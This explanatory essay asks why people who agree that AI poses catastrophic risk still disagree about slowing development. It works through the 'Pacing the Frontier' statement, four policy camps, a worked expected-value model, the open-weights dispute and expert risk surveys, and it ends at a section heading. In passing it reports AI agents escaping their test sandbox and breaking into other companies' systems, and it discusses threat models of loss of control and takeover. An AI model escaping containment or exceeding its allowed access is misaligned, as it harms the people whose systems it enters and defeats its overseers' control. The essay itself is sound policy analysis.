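# Why people who agree AI is risky still disagree about what to do

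## What is agreed, and how one risk estimate can support opposite policies

Many of the people who build the most capable AI systems, and a good number of academic researchers and politicians, think such systems could cause a catastrophe. Some think it could end in human extinction. They disagree about what to do. Some want development to continue with more testing, some want companies or governments to slow it down, and some want an international ban on the most powerful systems. Their estimates of how likely disaster is differ widely, but even two people who give the same probability can want opposite policies, as a short calculation shows.

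An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, though researchers word the definition differently. A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a stated AI catastrophe happening by a stated date. One much-feared route to catastrophe is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control in a way people cannot reverse. The main technical defence against loss of control is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them.

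### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). "Frontier" here means the most capable AI models at any given time. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over designing and training their successors, so each generation may arrive faster than people could have built it.

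The signatories added that society may therefore need to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for doing so. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the companies want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules at the same time.

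The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 in early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) also lists Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind. These people compete hard with one another, and in the same weeks some of their companies disagreed about open models, which anyone can download and run.

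The signatories are still a small minority of the industry. Andrew Trask compared the first evening's list with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI, 1.9% of Google and its DeepMind lab, and about 4% of the three together had signed, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. People don't sign things for many reasons, so these figures are a poor guide to what the other 96% think. OpenAI and Anthropic's endorsement of the statement as companies is better evidence of wide acceptance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the next day that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

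The timing also mattered, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their isolated environment during testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, investigators later estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack.

The signatories left open when to slow down, by how much, and who would decide. Nothing in the text is a call to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That is a fair description of some of them and a poor one of others. Take four people at a single company, OpenAI, whose comments Mowshowitz collected:

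- Leo Gao wrote that the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.
- Micah Carroll thought that people may soon and urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.
- Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.
- A researcher who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause.

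All four could sign because the request doesn't commit anyone to a view on how large the danger is or whether the moment has come. Mowshowitz thinks this is good drafting, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, thinks it plays down the danger. Soares objects to the phrase "emerging risks", which a casual reader will take to mean models that break out of test environments, whereas many signers have in mind AI that replaces humanity. He has a point about the effect on readers. A week after publication, the congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), citing a need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI", which the signatories had not requested.

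In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a similarly drafted statement. Its one sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed it. The organisers kept it to 22 words so that signatories would not disagree about the details, according to *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, a news article from the time. Unlike the 2023 statement, the 2026 one proposed an action, but it did not mention extinction. Neither text contains a policy, but together they cover a fair amount of common ground: the worst case is serious enough to plan for, competition makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone, and there is no mechanism for slowing down together.

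### Four responses

The policies people actually propose fall roughly into four groups.

- Continue with testing: companies go on building and check their models for dangers as they go. This is the Trump administration's position. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for outside evaluators and board oversight and otherwise leaves the companies to police themselves, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).
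- Conditional pacing: development continues, but companies or governments limit how fast capabilities grow, and each step up has to wait for adequate safeguards. Amodei and Altman both hold this view, and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed Amodei's version.
- Pause: developers stop work beyond a stated level for a time, typically until somebody can show that the next step is safe. Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, a plea to everyone who builds frontier AI, takes this position.
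- Prohibition: the law forbids superintelligence altogether. The campaign group behind ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* wants this, as does Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. In the US Senate the vehicle is Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for which the petitioners in Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* are seeking co-sponsors.

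The boundaries between the groups are unclear, and some people belong to two of them. Amodei signed the White House accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" and the job as done. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026 while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, but Fortune (2026) reported that both were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time. *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a public pledge from Team Human, calls for a "global slowdown through international agreements", which could mean pacing or a pause. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for immediate limits on one activity, the use of AI to improve AI.

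Conditional pacing has drawn the heads of the largest companies, so its content deserves a closer look. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September, is explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei proposes to get there in three steps:

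1. Each company gives a team of independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic has already committed itself to this.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

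In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added an outline for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In the same essay, he rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

OpenAI's version, *People must remain in control of the future*, followed on 30 November. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, start from the belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They take this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence may outstrip people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. But as Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman do not say where the first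 limit should lie, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. These are much the same gaps as in July.

Who should decide is the most contentious of these questions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's complaint about a commercial race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. Karpf would not let the industry set its own pace, however sincere its leaders are.

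### A calculation

So there is a danger that most of these people acknowledge, and there are at least four things to do about it. To see where they part company, it helps to take one decision and write down everything it depends on. Suppose the choice is between the present course and some particular slowdown. Six quantities matter:

- p is the chance of catastrophe on the present course, which is to say the person's risk estimate.
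- f is the share of that risk that the extra time would remove. This is the tractability of the problem: how much safety people can buy with a given amount of time.
- s is the chance that somebody manages to impose the slowdown and that it holds. It depends heavily on state capacity, the ability of governments to understand, impose, verify and keep up a policy.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
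- B is the benefit lost to delay. This is the cost of delay: the lives, income and strategic position that people forgo because AI's benefits arrive later.
- q is the risk that the slowdown itself adds, for instance because careful developers hold back and careless ones take the lead.

On the present course the expected loss from catastrophe is p·L, the probability times the size of the loss. A slowdown that holds takes away a share f of it, which saves f·p·L. But the slowdown holds only with probability s, so the saving to expect in advance is s·f·p·L. On the other side of the ledger are the lost benefits, B, and the expected loss from the added risk, q·L. Slowing down is worthwhile if

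s·f·p·L > B + q·L

Suppose Ana, Boris and Clara all put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. They agree that a slowdown that held would halve the risk (f = 0.5) and that attempting one would add half a percentage point of new risk (q = 0.5%). With B set to 1, L measures how many times worse a catastrophe is than the delay. Ana gives the slowdown an even chance of holding and sets L at 100. Boris agrees with Ana except that he gives the slowdown a one-in-ten chance of holding, and Clara agrees with Ana except that she sets L at 30.

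| | s | L | Gain from slowing, s·f·p·L | Cost of slowing, B + q·L | Verdict | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Slow down | 6% |
| Boris | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Carry on | 30% |
| Clara | 0.5 | 30 | 0.75 | 1.15 | Carry on | about 15% |

The numbers are illustrative, rounded to make the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured s or q for a real slowdown. The last column gives the risk estimate at which each person would change sides, which is the cost of slowing divided by s·f·L.

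Ana and Boris disagree about whether a slowdown would hold, which is a factual question. They could in principle settle it by looking at how governments have handled comparable agreements, or by watching a trial run. The value of s is their crux, the question whose answer would change one person's view on the main dispute. Boris would switch if he came to think s was above 30%.

Ana and Clara have no such question to investigate, because they expect the same events with the same probabilities. They disagree about how bad extinction is compared with delay. Perhaps Clara counts mainly the people now alive, many of whom would die of diseases that AI might have cured in time, while Ana also counts the generations who would never be born. Their disagreement is over an evaluative premise, a claim about what is good or acceptable rather than about what will happen, so no experiment on an AI system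 will resolve it. Clara would side with Ana if she were persuaded to set L above 50.

Given Boris's numbers, stressing how terrible extinction would be cannot win him over. His s·f·p comes to 0.5%, which is exactly the risk he thinks the slowdown adds. The two terms therefore cancel however large he makes L, leaving only the drawbacks of delay. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably fail, and that a failed attempt is dangerous, can care about extinction as much as anyone and still oppose a slowdown.

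The break-even column also shows why a risk estimate alone is a weak guide to which policies a person supports. Someone who put the risk at 25% but shared Boris's view of governments should oppose this slowdown, while someone who put it at 7% and shared Ana's view should support it. The break-even p also differs from an acceptable-risk threshold, which is the highest probability of catastrophe a person would accept in return for AI's benefits. Boris's break-even p is high because he has no faith in the slowdown, and he may still find a 10% risk unacceptable.

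### Real arguments in these terms

People in this debate rarely state all six quantities, but their arguments usually bear on at least one. In November 2026, Ralston and an essayist who writes as wolajacy (2026, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*) published opposite conclusions within two weeks of each other. Both accept that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and neither claims to be certain of it. They differ over B. Ralston thinks a stop would sacrifice fairly little, because specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can deliver many of the benefits without superintelligence, and because people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Wolajacy thinks it would sacrifice nearly everything. In wolajacy's view, AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on a long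 slump, and never developing superintelligence would be worse than running "even a moderate existential risk".

That is partly a forecast about whether investment would come back, and partly a judgement about how bad a future without superintelligence would be. Evidence from past investment slumps bears on the forecast, but Ralston and wolajacy could agree on the forecast and still disagree about how bad that future would be.

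Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause concern different variables. The claim that a pause is infeasible is about s. The worry that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first belongs under q, or under B if it is counted as lost strategic position. The great benefits of AI also belong under B. The last reason, that AI can be built safely, concerns p, and Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The September essay contains a high estimate of f: an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Someone who combines a high f with a low s for a full stop would naturally favor a milder measure that companies might keep to.

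### What the formula leaves out

Amodei would object to how the formula treats p. In the November essay, he complains about people who picture AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, when the size of the risk depends on how developers and governments behave. The formula can partly account for this, since p is the risk on the present course and a more careful course would have a lower one. People disagree about how much lower. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that good practice and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's whole strategy depends on this being true.

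A more technical weakness is that the formula counts the full B and the full q whether or not the slowdown holds. An agreement that fell apart after a month would delay AI's benefits by only about a month, so the formula probably overstates B. If B and q applied only when the slowdown held, s would multiply both sides and drop out. The comparison would then be 5 against 1.5 for both Ana and Boris, and 1.5 against 1.15 for Clara, so all three would favour slowing down. But it is just as easy to imagine a failed slowdown adding more risk than a successful one, because the careful companies stop and the others do not. The disagreement between Ana and Boris therefore depends on how much harm a failed slowdown would do, as well as on how likely a slowdown is to fail.

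The formula also weighs everything by multiplying probabilities by losses, so it cannot represent the view, held by some people, that no company may impose a risk of extinction on others without their consent, whatever the benefits.

Finally, governments usually have more options than one slowdown or nothing. They can require testing now, pace development later, keep a pause in reserve, and learn more about p and f in the meantime. The July request is one such option. Tools for verifying and enforcing a slowdown would raise s, and building them means giving up far less than slowing down does. Boris opposes a slowdown today but has a good reason to sign, since he would change his mind if the tools raised s above 30%. Clara can expect less from the tools, because with L at 30 she would want s above about 77% before backing the same slowdown.

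## Which danger people mean, and how likely they think it is

The calculation used a single p for the chance of catastrophe on the present course. In practice, people who give a number for p often have different catastrophes in mind, and a policy that would prevent one of them may do nothing about another, or make it worse. Most of the worries are of four kinds:

- Misaligned AI taking control: AI systems with aims that nobody intended bring about a loss of control. The natural remedies are alignment research, testing, and enough time to do both.
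- People seizing power with AI: the AI obeys its orders, but a government, a company or a small group gives them. Better alignment is no help here and could even hurt, since it hands the group a more obedient tool. The remedies are mostly political, such as independent oversight and competition.
- Misuse for weapons: criminals, terrorists or states use AI to attack computer systems or to make pathogens. This calls for keeping dangerous capabilities away from those who would abuse them, and for stronger defences.
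- Harms already occurring: false information, biased decisions, loss of privacy, lost jobs. A slowdown at the frontier would hardly affect these, because the models that cause them are already on the market.

The four dangers overlap. A model that is very good at breaking into computers should worry people who fear misaligned AI as well as people who fear criminals or a hostile government.

The mix of dangers can change whether a slowdown is worthwhile. Ana put the risk at 10%, expected a slowdown to halve it, and so wanted to slow down. Suppose she thinks that eight of those ten percentage points come from people seizing power, which the slowdown would not affect, and two from misaligned AI, which it would halve. The slowdown then removes one point out of ten, so f is 0.1 instead of 0.5. The gain drops from 2.5 to 0.5, below the cost of 1.5, so Ana should carry on, even though her overall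 risk estimate is still 10%.

### The dispute over open models

In July and August 2026, several heads of AI companies published competing statements about open models. Their dispute shows how different fears lead to opposite remedies. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, had just matched the best American ones, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Its developer had also made it open by publishing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using open Chinese models.

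On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared Microsoft's letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 corporate signatories that day, Fortune (2026) reported, and more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

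The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall a model after its release and altered copies are hard to trace. They think the risks are worth taking for two reasons. The first is that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability. The second is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers.

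Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, turned the worry about a few providers into a general theory of safety. A newspaper article of 28 July, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarised, gave the outline, and Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August, gave the full argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, however well its makers aligned it.
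2. If one person, company, government or AI system alone had superintelligence, everyone else would therefore come off worse.
3. Safety has to come from many people having AI of similar power and checking one another, as competitors do in an economy and rival institutions do in a democracy.

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He concludes that the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Someone who mainly fears that terrorists will get such a model would conclude nearly the opposite.

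Amodei had set out Anthropic's view in a statement on 27 July. He agrees with much of the letter and denies ever having wanted a ban on open weights. His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He too fears concentrated power, then, but this fear leads him to favor restrictions. He would stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thinks it makes little difference whether the resulting Chinese models are open, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the army.

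Amodei's second fear is misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, along with serious alignment failures. Open models do pose more risk here, because their developers cannot easily monitor how people use them or add safeguards later. Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Zuckerberg and Amodei both fear concentrated power, but they worry about different people holding it. Both want to keep American export controls on chips. They disagree about distillation, which Zuckerberg defends on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

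The main factual question is whether equal access to AI models helps defenders as much as attackers. Zuckerberg has a decent case in cybersecurity, because a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and repair a flaw. He notes that Hugging Face relied on openly available models to patch its systems after the July break-in.

Biology looks worse because attack could be much faster than defence. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defences take years to build even in the best case, as they did in the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. If so, giving everyone the same model would not balance the two sides. Zuckerberg's reply is thin. He says that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, proposes controls on physical materials and faster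 approval of treatments, and would change course if harmful examples began to appear. But with a pandemic, the first harmful example could be the catastrophe itself. Amodei would rather test models for such abilities before release. Whether models have them is one of the few points in the dispute that experiments could plausibly settle.

Spreading AI widely is a much less obvious remedy for misaligned AI. Zuckerberg argues that people will not trust personal AI agents with their affairs unless the agents share their goals, so developers will have solved alignment by the time billions of people use them. That doesn't follow, because people could easily come to trust an agent that behaves well on everything they can check.

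Recursive self-improvement is a harder problem for the theory, as Zuckerberg partly acknowledges. He writes that a self-improving system might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that companies devote most of their computing power to people's own goals and only enough to self-improvement to stay competitive. But a system with 10% of the computing power would still outweigh the other 90% by about eleven to one if it alone had the hundredfold gain.

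Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg had redefined safety as a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. Models, including one of Meta's, had by then hacked other companies at least three times, and Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, called on governments to arrange a pause (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

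Everyone in this dispute has recommended something that suits their own business. Nvidia sells chips to anybody who runs a model, Meta has struggled to keep up with companies that sell closed models, and Anthropic is one of those companies. That is a reason for some suspicion, but self-interest doesn't explain everything, since Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models and still signed the letter.

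### People who work on existential risk

Fear of concentrated power is also strong among people who work on existential risk, and it may be growing as the older fear of misaligned AI declines. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in that field, surveyed its upcoming attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

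The organisers also asked whether people who work on existential risk should spend more or less effort on various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, for example a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less work.

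That average combines respondents with different timelines, meaning forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Respondents who expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who gave a later date leaned quite strongly towards less. The organisers did not ask for reasons, but one plausible explanation is that people who expect a longer wait also expect researchers to have alignment working by then, which leaves the question of whose orders the AI will follow.

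Respondents could also choose, from 14 kinds of work, up to three that most needed a large increase in resources. They chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy most often. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, which might surprise someone who knew only that these respondents put the risk at 25%.

One researcher objected that the organisers had reported the participants' agreement as a finding about the field's leaders, after inviting them partly because they already shared a set of ideas. The researcher added that the organisers had given participants memos by prominent members of the same circle, urging more work on human takeover, and estimated that this circle accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. Another critic listed groups whose sharpest dissenters should have been there, including campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning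 researchers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

An organiser accepted that the guests had a particular outlook, as one would expect at an event about existential risk. But the attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading any. The organiser's main conclusion was that the leaders held a wide range of views.

Both are partly right. The answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 14% to 50%. Yet the lowest answer was 5%, which is about the median among AI researchers at large. The result on misaligned AI is also less reliable than it looks, because the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to rate something lower.

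### What larger groups of experts want and fear

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results, and the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) appeared in October 2025. Two of the survey's questions bear more directly on policy than the extinction figures it is best known for.

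One was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make the respondent most optimistic about humanity's future. The researchers disagreed about as much as they could:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Much faster than now | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster than now | 22.8% |
| The same as now | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower than now | 29.9% |
| Much slower than now | 4.8% |

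The other was how much society should prioritise safety research, and here 70% said more than it currently does.

Grace and colleagues told the AI researchers they surveyed to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the usual practical objections, that a slowdown would not hold or that careless developers would overtake careful ones. In terms of the formula, the assumption sets s at 1 and removes much of q. Even so, only about 35% wanted slower progress. Since 70% wanted more safety research, at least half of that group did not want a slowdown.

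These answers are three years old. The respondents expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. By August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI had announced that an internal model had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics and related fields. Researchers who had seen that might well answer the question about speed differently. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey lists the results only as "coming soon", so the 2023 answers are still the most recent available.

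Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Most respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for three scenarios that don't require an AI to turn against its makers: the spread of false information (86%), dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%).

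Few AI researchers named extinction as their main worry in a University College London survey, which asked more than 4,000 of them an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team coded 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%, according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, alignment and control for another 4.0%, and the concentration of power for 3.9%.

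Karanam takes this as a corrective to the media's interest in extinction. It is only partly one, because the question measures what comes to mind first. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could consistently answer "misinformation", since that is happening already and extinction probably won't. The survey therefore shows governments which harms AI researchers would raise first, but it is very weak evidence of how probable they think the worst case is.

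In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts for the probability of each of 24 AI risks. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was led from MIT and the University of Queensland. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The panel included academics, government policymakers, staff of national AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

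Each panellist also chose three top concerns for the next five years. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Power centralisation was second, at 23.5%.

Saeri and colleagues asked for each probability twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. This comes about as close as any of these surveys to measuring f for separate dangers, though for ordinary precautions rather than extra time. The average estimate fell from about 17% to 7% for a catastrophe from competition between developers, from about 17% to 9% for one from misaligned AI, and only from 18% to 11% for one from power centralisation. One panellist called this last risk stubborn because the companies that build AI are usually also the best placed to profit from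 it.

These comparisons are rough because Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the precautions only briefly, so the panellists may have imagined quite different ones. Still, the pattern fits the worry that measures aimed at AI models do less to address the risks posed by the people who own them.

### Why the numbers differ so much

The most recent forecasts of a very large catastrophe come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. LEAP asks its panel new questions in waves. Its experts are computer scientists, people from industry, economists and think-tank researchers. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part.

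The panel considered catastrophe in Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The catastrophe is that AI directly kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

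| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts put the risk for the end of the century at 2% or 10%, depending on how far AI gets in the next few years. Two people who agreed on how dangerous each scenario was could still give estimates that differed by a factor of five if one expected slow progress and the other expected rapid progress.

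It would be a mistake to put the 10% next to the summit's 25% and call the summit's attendees two and a half times as worried. The two groups answered different questions, and so did the respondents in the other studies:

| Source | What counts as a catastrophe | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% (median), 14.4% (mean) |
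| Forecasting Research Institute | AI directly kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% (median, rapid progress) |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Different definitions account for a good part of the spread in estimates. LEAP's experts had to count a disaster that killed a billion people even if the rest recovered, while respondents at the summit could leave it out. But a peaceful, permanent loss of human control would count at the summit and not in LEAP. The meaning of "disempowerment" is also unclear. One summit respondent would not call a situation disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

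Saeri and colleagues set a far lower bar for "catastrophe". People and businesses reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so about five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion without anybody dying. The low bar is the main reason a panel of experts could give 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a "catastrophe" within five years. LEAP's panellists also thought smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

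The reported risk also depends on the choice of average, because in each of these surveys a minority gives very high probabilities, which raise the mean without moving the median. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median is about a third of the mean, so a campaigner can quote the mean to alarm people or the median to reassure them.

Small changes in wording changed researchers' estimates. Grace and colleagues gave random groups of researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% when they asked about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", and 10% when they asked about the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so it cannot be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Each researcher saw only one version, so the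 answers were inconsistent only across the group. Naming a particular way for things to go wrong probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

Grace and colleagues also cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events.

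Estimates may depend as much on who is asked as on what they are asked about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject answered nearly the same question. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Two years of AI progress and slightly different wording explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction from AI also tend to be worried about it already.

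Critics suspect that AI Impacts' sample has a milder version of the same fault. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions came from what he called an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he doubted most respondents had done anything like a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

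Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take it. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and half of the respondents considered everyday harms before they saw any mention of extinction. Most tellingly, AI Impacts reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, so an excess of worried respondents cannot have produced that figure.

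Grace has less of an answer to Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but defends them because any policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess about the future. That seems fair. The survey is good evidence that ordinary AI researchers do not dismiss the danger, but it gives little reason to put the risk at 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

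Even forecasters who agree about the technology can disagree about the risk, because it depends partly on what governments do. In LEAP, optimists and pessimists both thought faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. But forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, though this did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released them.

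## Why months of structured argument barely moved the estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute tested twice whether people's risk estimates differ so much because they have never properly heard the other side. It ran a large tournament in 2022, then had 22 people argue for eight weeks in 2023. Neither study brought the two sides much closer, but the second showed fairly precisely what each side would need to see before changing its mind.

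### The persuasion tournament

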